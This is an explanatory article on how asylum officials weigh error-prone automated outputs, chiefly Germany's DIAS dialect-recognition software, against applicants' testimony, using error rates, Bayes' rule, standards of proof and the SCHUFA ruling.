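# How decision-makers weigh unreliable automated outputs against human testimony

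## The decision setting and the basic terms

How officials weigh unreliable automated outputs against human testimony is a question for evidence law, psychology and public administration. It arises when an official has to decide a disputed fact and a person's testimony conflicts with the output of a tool that often errs. The fact may be where an asylum seeker comes from, how old someone is, or whether a suspect was at a crime scene. Agencies that use such tools usually call the output an indication and say that a human decides. How much the output influences the human's decision is a separate question, and harder to answer.

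Asylum shows the setting most plainly because applicants so often lack papers. In Germany, 49.9% of the people who sought asylum in 2024 had no recognised identity documents, according to members of parliament from the party Die Linke. They gave that figure in the question that the federal government answered in *Ergänzende Informationen zur Asylstatistik für das Jahr 2025* (2026). They also said that 52.2% of applicants without papers received protection, excluding cases closed on formal grounds. The rate for all applicants, counted the same way, was 59.3%. The comparison doesn't account for nationality, so the seven-point gap means little by itself, but a missing passport is clearly weak evidence that someone has no claim.

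The *Practical Guide on Evidence and Risk Assessment* (2024), from the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA), explains to case officers why asylum files contain so little evidence. People flee without a chance to collect documents, and sending for the documents later can endanger relatives. Persecutors try to leave no trace. The officer can't ask the home government, because confidentiality rules forbid contact that would expose the applicant. The applicant's own statements are often the only evidence.

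### An invented case

Karim, a hypothetical asylum applicant, has no passport. In his interview, through an interpreter, he says that he grew up in a market town in country A and left after a militia threatened his family. He describes the school and the road that floods every spring, but he is vague about who ran the town. Earlier, at registration, he spoke into a telephone for two minutes while software compared his speech with recordings of regional dialects, similar to the software Germany's asylum office uses. The printout in his file reads "country B, 71%". Underneath is a note that the result is only an indication and cannot be the sole ground for refusing an application. People from A usually receive protection, while people from B seldom do.

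The case officer has other interviews that week. Her authority has six months for an ordinary examination, extendable by up to six more in certain circumstances, and three months for an accelerated one under the EU's Asylum Procedures Regulation (EUR-Lex text). She must examine the application objectively, impartially and individually, taking into account Karim's statements, his personal circumstances and current information about his country. German procedures took 8.7 months on average in 2024, according to the questioners' preamble to a companion answer from the German government.

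Delay is also an argument for adopting automated tools. The Bundesministerium des Innern's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zum Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz in der Migrationsverwaltung* (2026), a draft bill on artificial intelligence in migration administration, opens by stating that many offices lack the staff to process cases within a reasonable time. This shortage makes a dialect tool attractive, but it also leaves officers less time to question the tool's output.

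She must also give reasons. The EUAA tells officers to state clearly in the decision why they reached their conclusions, to let the applicant or a lawyer see the information behind them, and to let the applicant explain possible adverse credibility findings before the decision. Karim should therefore hear about the printout while he can still answer it, perhaps by explaining that his mother came from B.

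### Outputs, testimony and findings

The line "country B, 71%" is an automated output, which is anything a tool reports about a case, whether a label, a score, a match or an estimate. Karim's statement that he comes from country A is testimony, a person's own statement offered as a reason to believe its content. The note under the printout is a caveat, a stated limit on an output. An error rate or a warning about poor telephone lines would also be a caveat.

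An indication is evidence that the officer weighs with the rest and that leaves the question open. A determination settles the question for the purposes of the decision. If the officer writes that Karim comes from B, she has made a determination about his origin, and she bases the rest of the decision on it, including her assessment of what would happen to him on return.

According to the EUAA, an authentic and valid passport can establish citizenship alone, whereas a driving licence may help establish it only in combination with other evidence, such as a birth certificate, school and work papers and the applicant's statements. A low-reliability output is similar to the driving licence because it is wrong often enough that it cannot settle the question alone. The agency also advises that credible statements may suffice by themselves, even where the additional evidence is highly unreliable.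 This advice does not oblige the officer to accept the printout over Karim's statements when the two conflict.

### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

Imagine that the supplier of Karim's tool advertises an accuracy of 80%. It tested the tool on 1,000 speakers who all said they came from A, of whom 800 told the truth and 200 did not, and it counted an output as right when it agreed with a true claim or contradicted a false one. Such a tool can go wrong in two ways. A false alarm is an output that contradicts a true claim. A missed falsehood is an output that agrees with a false one. Very different tools can reach the same 80%:

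| Tool (invented figures) | False alarms among 800 true claims | Missed falsehoods among 200 false claims | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karim's tool | 120 (15%) | 80 (40%) | 80% |
| A more suspicious tool | 200 (25%) | 0 (0%) | 80% |
| A program that agrees with everyone | 0 (0%) | 200 (100%) | 80% |

The program in the bottom row is as accurate as the others, but it is useless because it prints "country A" whatever the recording contains. The suspicious tool catches every false claim but contradicts one truthful speaker in four. An accuracy figure counts false alarms and missed falsehoods equally, although they affect different people. A false alarm may contribute to sending a truthful person back to danger, while a missed falsehood may give protection to someone who has no right to it. How many errors of one kind to accept to avoid one of the other is a question of values, which a supplier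 does not address by quoting only the overall accuracy.

Overall accuracy also depends on who is in the test. If Karim's tool is run on a group in which half the claims are false, its accuracy drops to 72.5%, even though its error rates are still 15% and 40%. The drop comes from a change in the base rate, which is the share of comparable cases in which the claim is false, before anyone sees an output. An officer needs the two error rates separately because the likelihood ratio, the usual measure of how strongly an output counts as evidence, depends on both.

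Human checks also raise false alarms. In one of the EUAA's model cases, a young woman says she comes from country C. Her account lacks detail and conflicts with published information about the country, and she cannot explain why. Then she submits a reliable passport from C. Women of her social class live mostly inside the home and learn little about the world outside it. The officer did not know this, and she had thought it too obvious to mention. Comparing her answers with country information had cast doubt on a true claim. Testimony and the methods for testing it have error rates too, even if nobody records them in the case file.

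The 71% on Karim's printout is a confidence score, which the software computes for one recording from how closely the speech resembles the samples in its reference set. Accuracy describes how a tool performed over many cases, so a tool with an accuracy of 80% could still print a confidence score of 99% on every sheet. Reading the score as a 71% chance that Karim comes from B requires a check that can't be made from the printout alone. Someone would have to collect past recordings with scores near 71%, find out where the speakers really came from, and count how many came from the country on the label. If about 71 in 100 did, the scores are well calibrated, at least for speakers like those. If only 50 did, the scores are too high.

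Even a well-calibrated score measures only what the developers designed the software to measure, which may differ from what the officer needs to know. If the reference set has no samples from Karim's part of A, the software can only choose among the dialects in the set, and the closest may be one from B. A correct label also describes only a person's speech. A boy who grew up in A with a mother from B might speak a dialect from B and still be telling the truth about his home.

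### How sure the official has to be

How the officer should treat her remaining doubt depends on rules unrelated to software. The UN refugee agency (UNHCR) defines the basic terms in its guidance, the *Note on Burden and Standard of Proof in Refugee Claims* (1998). The burden of proof is the duty of the person who alleges a fact to produce evidence for it. In refugee cases, the official shares the duty to establish and evaluate the facts. Karim has to give a truthful account, and the officer has to help him present the relevant facts and check what she can.

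The standard of proof is the threshold that the evidence must reach. In common-law countries, criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, and civil courts decide on the balance of probabilities, meaning what is more likely than not. A refugee claimant faces an easier test. According to the UNHCR, the official need not be fully convinced of every assertion, and to establish the fear of persecution, it is enough that persecution is reasonably possible. British judges have described this standard as a reasonable degree of likelihood, and Australian judges have described it as a real chance. In countries with legal systems based on Roman law, the question is instead whether the evidence creates a deep conviction in the judge. Marchese, a legal researcher at Bocconi University, says the lack of a unified European system of proof is one of the difficulties judges face in these cases.

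An automated output that is strong enough to defeat a claim under one standard of proof may be too weak to defeat it under another. The UNHCR describes two American procedures with different tests. To stop a deportation through withholding, a person must show that persecution is more likely than not. Asylum requires only a reasonable possibility, and in *INS v. Cardoza-Fonseca* the Supreme Court accepted that a fear can be well founded when the chance is below 50%. If the officer hears Karim, reads the printout and puts the chance that he comes from A at 40%, and both sides agree that he would face persecution in A and none in B, then his risk of persecution is also about 40%. That fails the test for withholding but could pass the test for asylum. No court calculates the risk this crudely, and some might require him to establish his origin before they consider risk at all.

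Some doubt nearly always remains, and the principle for handling it is the benefit of the doubt. In the UNHCR's version, remaining doubt should not count against an applicant whose story is on the whole coherent and plausible. *Regulation (EU) 2024/1347* (2024), which the European Union has applied since 1 July 2026, turns this into a rule about missing evidence. Officials may not demand further proof of an unsupported statement if the applicant has made a genuine effort, has handed over the evidence they have and explained what is missing, is generally credible, and has given a coherent and plausible account that does not "run counter to available specific and general information".

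That last condition matters a good deal for Karim. If the officer treats "country B, 71%" as specific information that his account runs counter to, he loses the protection of the rule because of a low-reliability output that nobody has yet weighed against the interview. If she treats it as one doubtful item among several, the rule may still help him. The condition does not specify how reliable such information must be. The EUAA reprints a passage from *J.K. and others v Sweden*, a European Court of Human Rights judgment, that suggests a limit. It requires the applicant to provide a satisfactory explanation when information gives "strong reasons" to question what he says. A label from a tool that contradicts 15% of truthful speakers seems like a reason to ask Karim more about his town, but it is harder to see it as a strong reason to disbelieve him.

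### Three questions about weight

Evidential weight is how far an item of evidence should move, or does move, belief in a claim. Disputes over automated outputs often confuse three questions: what weight the output deserves, what weight officials say they give it, and what weight they actually give it. The answers can differ, and the rest of the subject is organized around these questions.

For Karim, the deserved weight depends on the tool's two error rates, how closely his recording resembles those used to test the tool, and what else is in the file. An officer could roughly estimate this weight without knowing how her colleagues behave.

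The stated weight appears in the note under the printout, and in laws and policy papers. Under the Bundesministerium des Innern's draft of 25 June 2026, for example, tools may point staff to contradictory, incomplete or unusual statements, but they do not replace the legal assessment or shape the decision in any binding way. The draft would also let the authorities match an applicant's details against publicly available internet data if they already have well-founded doubts about a statement that matters to the decision. Staff would always have to assess the results by hand. These procedural commitments are good evidence of what the ministry intends, but almost no evidence of what a busy caseworker will do when a match appears on the screen, especially since she will have doubted the applicant before she ran the search.

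Measuring how much weight officers actually give the printout requires comparing decisions. One could give Karim's file to two hundred officers, include the printout for a randomly chosen hundred, and see how many more officers in that group find that he comes from B. A large difference might reveal automation bias, which is giving an automated output more weight than it deserves. No difference might reveal under-use, since even a poor tool may deserve some weight. An officer's written reasons are weaker evidence. She can write in good faith that she disbelieved Karim because he was vague about who ran his town, when she only pressed him on it because she had read "country B" before he came in.

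## When an output is an indication and when it decides the case

Germany's Federal Office for Migration and Refugees (BAMF) has used dialect recognition software since 2017 to help establish where asylum seekers come from. The software, DIAS (*Dialekt-Identifizierungs-Assistent*), produces a printout much like the one Karim's officer found in his file. BAMF says that the result is an indication and that an officer decides the case. Outsiders can check that claim in some detail because BAMF's internal instructions and some of its figures are public.

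### From the telephone to the interview

BAMF's *Identitätsfeststellung* (2024), the internal instruction on establishing identity, allows staff to test applicants aged 14 or over who have no valid passport or other identity paper, or whose papers or account staff doubt. The applicant must also speak, or claim to speak, Dari, Farsi or one of five broad Arabic dialects: Maghrebi, Egyptian, Iraqi, Levantine and Gulf. Staff skip the test if the European visa database shows that the applicant was issued a visa, because BAMF then considers identity and nationality sufficiently clear.

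The recording takes place when the applicant files the claim. According to BAMF's *Sprach- und Dialekterkennung DIAS Release 3.1* (2022), a tutorial for office staff, an employee types the file number into a web page and the system rings an office telephone. The applicant takes the receiver and describes a picture in their mother tongue for at least two minutes. The program then checks whether it has enough speech and whether the line was too noisy. If the recording fails either check, the program displays "not sufficient" and the employee should repeat the recording. Otherwise, the employee sends the report to the electronic case file with one click.

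In Verfassungsblog's *Where Are You Really From?* (2026), Juliane Beck describes how DIAS compares the recording with statistical models of each dialect, using pronunciation, the frequency of particular sounds and sentence structure. It gives percentages, such as 85% Gulf, 10% Levantine and 5% Maghrebi. None of these labels identifies a country. People speak Levantine Arabic in Syria, Lebanon, Jordan and the Palestinian territories, so the label can't distinguish a Syrian from a Lebanese applicant. Someone still has to work out what the dialect implies about the person's origin.

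That task falls to the officer who reads the report and then conducts the interview. If the report indicates a different country from the one the applicant named, BAMF requires the officer to raise the contradiction and give the applicant a chance to clear it up, a step German officials call a *Vorhalt*. The same duty appears in BAMF's *Sprachbiometrie*, an older instruction from when staff still printed the report and scanned it into the file.

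The officer also ticks one of two boxes to record whether or not the report supports the applicant's statements. The tick does not reflect the percentages, so a contradicting score of 51% can get the same tick as one of 95%. There is no box for a report that did not help either way.

If considerable doubts remain after the interview, BAMF can commission a language analysis from an outside expert. According to BAMF's *Anfrage nach dem Informationsfreiheitsgesetz* (2022), a reply to a freedom of information request, the expert receives a new recording of about 30 minutes. Nobody with linguistic training rechecks the DIAS result itself. The internal instruction reserves expert analysis for exceptional cases, such as offenders, people in detention, security cases and court-ordered analyses. FIfF-Kommunikation, a German journal on computing and society, described the software as an attempt to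 replace the expert analyses BAMF had previously relied on. An ordinary applicant like Karim would therefore probably not get the check most likely to reveal a mistake in his result.

### What the figures show

The German federal government published most of the available figures in two answers to members of parliament, *Einsatz von Dialekterkennungssoftware im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge* (August 2022) and *Einsatz von IT-Assistenzsystemen und Künstlicher Intelligenz im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge* (November 2023).

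| Period | Uses of DIAS | Reports that did not support the applicant's account |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 9,923 | 21% |
| 2021 | 15,052 | 22% |
| 2022 | 29,632 | 22% |
| First half of 2023 | 22,947 | 19% |

Much of the growth came after BAMF added Dari, Farsi and Pashto at the end of July 2022. (It dropped Pashto again in April 2023.)

A report that doesn't support an account may have identified a false claim, or it may be a false alarm. The percentages in the last column include both, and the later section on evidential weight estimates how they might divide. The percentages also depend on boxes that officers tick by hand, and the government warned that the data were of limited reliability. An officer may tick the box after the interview, so some ticks may reflect how convincing she found the applicant's explanation as well as what the software reported.

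Results differed widely by nationality. In the first half of 2022, the report failed to support the claims of 3.0% of Moroccans and 70.6% of Sudanese. For Yemenis the share rose from 8.7% in 2021 to 72.2% in the first half of 2022. The rise may reflect a different group of applicants or a change in the software, since BAMF retrained its models for the first time in 2021. The groups may also have been very small, because the government withheld figures only for groups of fewer than ten, and the two Yemeni percentages would fit 2 people out of 23 and 13 out of 18. But none of the software's five Arabic labels is Sudanese or Yemeni. A truthful speaker from Khartoum might be labelled Egyptian or "other dialect", and an officer who doesn't know that the software lacks a Sudanese model could easily misread the result.

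These results by nationality also cover far fewer people than BAMF tested. Stateless people accounted for 0.7% of the tests in 2021, or roughly 100 recordings, but the government gave no result for them because it had fewer than ten cases. The government included only people without passports who applied in person for the first time, which may explain some of the gap. Missing ticks may explain some of the rest.

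The government measures the software's performance by its recognition rate, the share of test recordings it identifies correctly. For the Arabic dialects, this rate rose from about 80% in 2017 to about 85% in 2022 and about 87% in 2023. Dari and Farsi started at 73%. BAMF had trained the Dari model on only 614 recordings, compared with 6,680 for Levantine Arabic. Members of parliament asked for error rates for each dialect, but the government gave a single recognition rate for all five Arabic dialects together. It also did not describe the speakers in the tests, so it's hard to know how well the figures apply to a nervous applicant on an office telephone.

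More recent information is scarce. According to Beck's Verfassungsblog article, BAMF now gives a rate of "up to 85%", which is lower and less precise than the 2023 figure. Linguists last properly checked the training data in 2023, and BAMF has bought no new data since. An independent evaluation could settle some of this. BAMF had once expected evaluation results in the second quarter of 2018, but when asked for them in a 2022 freedom of information request, it replied that an evaluation was still planned. A technical university in Nuremberg carried one out in 2024, but as of June 2026 its results were unpublished and had no publication date.

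### The claim that there is no error rate

In 2023, members of parliament asked how often DIAS had produced wrong results. The German government gave the recognition rate and added that there was no "error rate" in the sense of the question. It said the results were only an indication of origin for officers to consider at the interview. It had given the same answer in 2022, and said the same of a tool that analyses names.

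This argument fails because how an officer uses a result has no effect on how often the result is wrong. By the government's own figure, the software correctly identifies 87% of the recordings in a test, which implies a 13% error rate whether or not the officer follows the report.

The government could have offered a better defence. The question was about real cases, and to count the errors in those, BAMF would need to know where the applicants came from. It often can't find out, which is why it used the software. Even when the software identifies a dialect correctly, the result can wrongly cast doubt on where the applicant comes from. From an answer like this, officers would have learned that nobody knew the error rate in practice. BAMF could start to measure it by comparing the genuine passports that some applicants produce later with the software's earlier reports on them. The sample would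 be imperfect, since people who can obtain passports probably differ from those who can't, but it would be much better than nothing.

The government's reasoning also overlooks that an officer needs the error rate more when the DIAS result is only an indication. She has to weigh the result against a person's testimony, and she can't do that sensibly without some idea of how reliable it is. If a law made the result binding, she could apply it without knowing how often it was wrong, although the legislators ought to know.

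Official descriptions of the output's status differ too. In 2022 the Bundesregierung wrote that the results could neither confirm nor refute an applicant's account and had no evidential character (*keinen Beweischarakter*). In 2023 it described them as one of several indications used to clarify origin. According to BAMF's instruction, the software can help verify or falsify a country of origin. The government probably meant only that a report proves nothing by itself, which would still allow officers to give it some weight. Taken literally, though, the 2022 wording means that an officer who finds Karim convincing at the interview should ignore the printout.

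### What BAMF treats as settled

The same instruction covers other evidence about origin, and the differences in its rules are revealing:

| Evidence | What BAMF tells the officer to do |
|---|---|
| Visa in the European database | Treat identity and nationality as sufficiently clear and do without the dialect, phone and name tools |
| Expert language analysis | Change the recorded country of origin before deciding if the expert assigns the speaker to another country clearly, or with high or predominant probability |
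| DIAS report | Raise contradictions at the interview, then tick "supports" or "does not support" |
| Phone data report | Raise contradictions at the interview; the data cannot prove identity or nationality |
| Name analysis | Take the result into account at the interview as an indication without probative force |

The rule on visas is effectively a determination, though it isn't called one. The rule on expert analysis comes close to one, since even a predominant probability is enough to change the country on record. For the three automated tools, BAMF prescribes questions and leaves the conclusion to the officer. The rules, at least as written, therefore do distinguish between an indication and a determination.

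BAMF calls all three outputs indications, although they can hardly deserve the same weight. The name tool compares the spelling of an Arabic name with a database of about a billion names and can show, for instance, that the name is rare in Syria and more common in Libya. Staff used it 27,385 times in 2022. The result supported the applicant's account in 26% of cases, failed to support it in 25%, and was of no use to officers in the remaining 49%. The German government declined to explain how the tool works, citing the developer's intellectual property.

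The phone tool summarises which countries a person calls, the languages of their messages, the country domains of websites they visit and where the phone has been. A BAMF lawyer has to approve the report before the officer may see it. Mrkaja (2025) reported in *KI-Einsatz beim BAMF* that 73% of phone readouts in the first half of 2023 produced nothing usable. According to an earlier government answer, the readouts "refuted" an applicant's identity in only about 3% of cases. The BAMF instruction on dialect results states that staff cannot rank the analysis results in a general hierarchy. An officer who is told that an output is an "indication" therefore learns which procedure to follow, but almost nothing about how much weight to give it.

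### How an indication can decide a case

The rest of an asylum decision depends on the finding about origin, so an output that influences only that finding can reverse the outcome. This can happen in several ways, even while everyone still calls the output an indication.

The simplest reason an indication ends up deciding a case is a lack of other evidence. BAMF describes the DIAS report as one indication among many, but Beck points out in Verfassungsblog that, apart from the applicant's own statements, dialect is often the only reliable information about origin. If the officer has only Karim's testimony and a printout that contradicts it, whichever she finds more convincing decides the case. Adding the name analysis might not help much. If his mother came from B, his name and dialect could both point there for that reason, and the two results together would be little more evidence than one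 alone.

The report can also influence the testimony itself. The government says DIAS helps officers ask targeted questions about origin. That's a sensible use, but applicants whose report contradicts their account face a different interview. An officer who has read "country B, 71%" may spend an hour asking about the streets and officials of Karim's town instead of ten minutes. Most people will make some mistakes in an hour of such questions, and those mistakes count against their testimony.

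According to Mrkaja, Stephan Scheel, a political sociologist who interviewed BAMF staff anonymously, describes a harsher version of this, in which staff deliberately try to intimidate applicants and entangle them in contradictions. The passage concerns phone data and rests on what staff told one researcher, so it doesn't show how common the practice is or whether it extends to DIAS. Under the BAMF instruction, officers should not normally refer to the phone data report in the decision, because they can cite the interview in which they discussed its results. There is a fair reason to leave the report out, since the decision then relies on answers that the applicant had a chance to give, but the omission also makes it harder for a reader to discover that a phone report prompted the questions.

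A contradicting report also shifts some of the burden of proof. Before it arrived, Karim had to give a coherent and plausible account. Now he must also explain why the report contradicts that account. This is easy if he knows the cause, such as a parent from B or years spent abroad. But if the software simply misidentified his speech, nothing in his life explains the result, and he can only repeat that he comes from A. The right to respond is therefore least useful to victims of technical errors.

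Applicants can't examine the software. BAMF refused to release its data protection impact assessment for DIAS on the ground that applicants could learn how the tool works and practise features of a more favourable dialect. The concern has some basis, since a test of origin is of little use if people can rehearse for it. PRO ASYL's *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf des Bundesministeriums des Innern* (2026), the refugee organisation's response to the interior ministry's draft law on AI in migration administration, objects that people whom BAMF has rejected cannot understand how the system reached an assessment that mattered to their case, or how to rebut it.

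Finally, an output can have a large influence because nobody keeps track of it. Beck reports in Verfassungsblog that BAMF could not say precisely how officers weigh the DIAS report in their final decisions. BAMF also doesn't count how often doubts about origin lead to an expert analysis. Admittedly, officers don't assign a numerical weight to testimony, and few legal systems would want them to. But officers have long experience of judging what people tell them, whereas Beck found that BAMF staff receive no proper training in how DIAS works or in its limits. Without records, neither BAMF nor its critics can tell whether officers follow the reports too often.

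### The case for BAMF's approach

BAMF's strongest argument is that its tools can help people who have no papers. It told Mrkaja that reading out their phones gives these applicants a way to make their statements credible and confirm them. The same argument applies to DIAS, whose reports supported the applicant's account in about four cases out of five. Such independent support may be valuable to someone with no passport and no witnesses. However, this argument assumes that the reports influence officers' judgments. If a matching dialect can make an officer more confident in Karim, BAMF can't deny that a contradicting one can make her less confident.

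The procedure has other merits. Staff tell applicants what the test is for and that the result will go into the file. Raising a contradiction openly is much fairer than silently holding it against someone. The instruction on phone data also provides that if a passport later proves a person's identity and nationality, the officer must base the decision on the passport, even if she confronted the applicant with a conflicting report. Documents clearly take precedence over the output, but it is much less clear whether testimony can.

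Court records don't resolve this. Beck found that no cases about DIAS were pending in June 2026. That could mean the reports rarely matter, or that applicants know too little about them to object. An appeal against a refusal may also depend on the person's origin and have a DIAS report in the file without anyone regarding it as a case about DIAS.

In February 2023, the Federal Administrative Court held that BAMF had acted unlawfully by reading data from phones without considering less intrusive means. Parliament then changed the law to distinguish between extracting the data and evaluating them, and BAMF continued to extract data before the interview. The case concerned when the authorities may intrude on someone's private life, so the ruling offers little guidance on how much an officer may rely on the results.

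### Two tests

One way to tell an indication from a determination is to ask whether the decision would have been different without the output. Karim's officer can't answer this just by imagining the file without the printout, because her questions, and therefore his answers, depended on it. A proper comparison would need a second officer to interview him without having seen the printout.

Even then, a single changed decision would prove little. When the evidence is finely balanced, a weak indication can legitimately tip it, just as a vague answer about a school might. It would be more worrying if the output regularly changed decisions when the rest of the evidence was strong, because that would suggest officers were letting it settle the question.

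The other test is whether the applicant's testimony alone could have outweighed the output. Before the interview, a supervisor could ask the officer what Karim might say that would persuade her he comes from A despite the printout. If she can describe such an answer, she is still treating the printout as an indication. If nothing short of a passport would persuade her, the printout has already decided the case for any applicant who doesn't have one.

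BAMF could apply this test to its own files. Suppose DIAS results contradicted the stated origins of 1,000 applicants without papers, and officers accepted only 20 of those claims. The output would then be deciding cases, unless nearly all the contradicted claims were false. If officers accepted 500, testimony could evidently prevail. BAMF could compare this acceptance rate with the rate for applicants whose results supported them, though some difference is to be expected because a tool with any value should contradict false claims more often than true ones. It could also check whether officers respond differently to a score of 55% and one of 95%. The analysis should use the original percentages, since the tick in the file may already reflect the officer's conclusion.

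### The SCHUFA ruling

With some exceptions, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation might try to avoid this rule by having a computer calculate a score and a human sign the decision. The EU Court of Justice considered a version of this problem in a consumer credit case, *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (C-634/21), decided on 7 December 2023.

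SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender refused them a loan, one person asked SCHUFA about the data behind their score. SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms and claimed that the details were a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions. This is similar to BAMF's position that DIAS supplies an indication and an officer decides.

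The Court rejected the argument and held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The Court reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in legal protection, because the lender making the formal decision would not know how the score was calculated, and the credit agency that did know could deny having made a decision.

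The ruling doesn't automatically make a DIAS report a decision. BAMF both produces the report and decides the case, so an applicant at least knows which authority to ask for an explanation. An officer also hears the applicant in person, which lenders checking a credit score generally don't do. And Article 22 allows automated decisions under a law with suitable safeguards. The chance to answer a contradiction at the interview might be one such safeguard, though it is of limited use to an applicant who can't find out how the software reached its result.

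The part of the ruling that carries over to DIAS is the Court's attention to how people use a score in practice, whatever its supplier calls it. The Court gave no numerical threshold for drawing strongly on a score, but the German court that referred the case had found that banks refused consumers' loan applications in almost all cases where the score was insufficient. No comparable figure is available for DIAS. BAMF could produce one by counting how often its officers accept an applicant's stated origin after the software has contradicted it.

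## How much weight an unreliable output deserves

An output deserves weight only if it is more likely under one answer to the disputed question than under the other. Even an accurate output can fail this test. Mrkaja cites a BAMF decision-maker who told the sociologist Scheel that the dialect spoken around Daraa, a Syrian city near the Jordanian border, makes it impossible to check whether someone really comes from there. Suppose DIAS correctly labels that dialect "Levantine" 99 times out of 100. A Jordanian from the border area who falsely claims to come from Daraa will get the label as often as a truthful Syrian, so the label should not change how much the officer believes the claim.

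### Bayes' rule in odds form

The likelihood ratio expresses this as a number. It is the probability of the output if the claim is false, divided by its probability if the claim is true. For the speaker from Daraa, it is 99% divided by 99%, or 1, so the label deserves no weight in deciding between Syria and Jordan. Karim's tool contradicts 60% of false claims and 15% of true ones, so a contradiction has a likelihood ratio of 4. An agreement has a ratio of 40% divided by 85%, or just under half.

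Bayes' rule explains what to do with the ratio:

odds that the claim is false after the output = odds that it is false before the output × likelihood ratio

In symbols, with F for a false claim, T for a true one, E for the output and a vertical bar for "given":

P(F | E) / P(T | E) = P(F) / P(T) × P(E | F) / P(E | T)

In the invented test of Karim's tool, 200 claims were false and 800 were true, so the odds that a claim was false were 1 to 4. The tool contradicted 120 of the false claims and 120 of the true ones, so it was four times as likely to contradict a false claim as a true one. A contradiction therefore raised the odds to even. An officer who knew only that the tool had contradicted a claim in the test should have thought the claim equally likely to be true or false.

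Statisticians often take logarithms, which turns the multiplication into addition. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (2025), a paper on how to express evidence from statistical models, calls the logarithm of the likelihood ratio the "weight-of-evidence". On this scale, an output with a ratio of 1 adds nothing, and outputs with ratios of 4 and one quarter cancel out. This logarithm is a precise measure of how much weight an output deserves as evidence, although legal writers also use "weight of evidence" in other senses.

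The rule needs two inputs, which can come from different people. *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) describes an approach to forensic evidence that goes back to the statistician Dennis Lindley. The expert supplies the likelihood ratio, and the judge or jury supplies the prior odds (the odds before the evidence). In an asylum case, the agency that runs the tool is best placed to supply the ratio. BAMF instead gives its officers percentages for each dialect, which are not likelihood ratios.

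### A calculation from the German figures

The German figures allow a rough calculation, but it is arithmetic on stated assumptions and not a measurement. Take the 19% of DIAS reports that did not support the applicant's account in the first half of 2023. Assume, from the 87% recognition rate, that the software contradicts 13% of true accounts. Assume also that it contradicts 90% of false ones, which is a guess. If f is the share of accounts that are false, the contradictions must add up as follows:

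0.13 × (1 − f) + 0.90 × f = 0.19

This gives f = 0.06 / 0.77, or about 8%. Of every 1,000 applicants, 922 are truthful and 78 are not. The software contradicts 120 of the truthful applicants and 70 of the others, so about 63% of the contradictions are false alarms.

The likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.13, or about 7, which is fairly high. But there are almost twelve truthful applicants for every untruthful one, so the 13% of truthful applicants who are flagged outnumber the 90% of untruthful applicants who are flagged.

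On these assumptions, an officer who reads a contradicting report should raise her estimate that the account is false from 8% to 37%. If she ignored the report, she would give it too little weight. If she concluded that the applicant had probably lied, she would be committing base-rate neglect, which is judging a case by the output alone and ignoring how common false claims are. A closely related mistake, the prosecutor's fallacy, is to confuse the probability of the evidence given innocence with the probability of innocence given the evidence. She would make this mistake if she reasoned that, because the software contradicts only 13% of truthful people, an applicant it has contradicted has only a 13% chance of being truthful, when the correct figure is 63%.

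The results change if the software catches fewer false accounts, or if one uses the 22% of contradicting reports from 2022:

| False accounts contradicted (assumed) | All reports that contradict | True accounts | False alarms among contradictions | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 19% | 92% | 63% | 6.9 |
| 90% | 22% | 88% | 52% | 6.9 |
| 60% | 19% | 87% | 60% | 4.6 |
| 60% | 22% | 81% | 48% | 4.6 |

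In every row, a contradicting report is about as likely to be a false alarm as not, but every row assumes that the software contradicts 13% of true accounts. If it contradicted 5% of true accounts and 90% of false ones, and 19% of all reports were contradictions, only 22% of the contradictions would be false alarms. If it contradicted 19% of true accounts, all of the contradictions would be false alarms. The result depends more on this false-alarm rate than on any other input, and nobody has published the rate for DIAS.

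Phone data provide one rough outside check on the share of false accounts. In their preamble to the Bundesregierung's *Einsatz von IT-Assistenzsystemen im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge* (2018), an earlier answer to parliament, the questioners cited results from about 2,000 phones that BAMF had analysed between January and July 2018. The data confirmed the applicant's account in 34% of cases, refuted it in 2%, and were of no use in the rest. About one in 18 usable results, or just under 6%, was therefore a refutation. This is close to the 8% calculated above, but phone data can wrongly refute a true account or miss a false one, and the two figures cover different applicants.

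### Why the inputs are shaky

A recognition rate measures how often the software identifies dialects correctly, but the officer is asking about countries. A correct dialect label can contradict a true account, as it might if Karim's mother came from B. The software can also misidentify a dialect without contradicting the account, if people in the claimed country speak both the actual dialect and the one the software reports. So 13% is only a stand-in for the false-alarm rate, and it could be too high or too low. The 19% also includes speakers of Dari and Farsi, while the 87% covers only Arabic.

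Differences between BAMF offices suggest that the simple picture is wrong in some way. By November 2018, staff had recorded whether the software's result supported the applicant's account in 2,333 cases, and in 427 of them (18%) it did not. The result failed to support the account in 2 of 354 cases at the Heidelberg office and in 61 of 112 at Eisenhüttenstadt. If the software contradicted 13% of true accounts at Heidelberg, that office should have recorded about 46 contradictions even if every applicant was telling the truth.

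The applicants' origins may explain part of this. Half of the people tested at Eisenhüttenstadt said they came from Sudan or Chad, and the software has no label specific to either country. At Heidelberg, one person out of 510 said so. The timing of the records may explain more. According to the German federal government, staff entered this information after the interview, so the ticks may partly reflect officers' own conclusions. If they do, the calculation above starts from the wrong number.

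Test recordings may also differ from the recordings that officers rely on. BAMF (2022) said that most of its training data came from linguistic institutions that collect speech samples, whereas an applicant describes a picture over an office telephone. In *Lithuanian Dialect Speech Recognition Study*, Jarašiūnas (2026) found that a transcription program had a word error rate of 10.6% on telephone recordings from the collection used to train it, and 44.9% on independent customer-service calls. The study comes from a company that sells speech technology, and it tested a different task, so the size of the gap can't be applied to DIAS. But it is a good reason not to assume that a test result of 87% would hold at a BAMF office.

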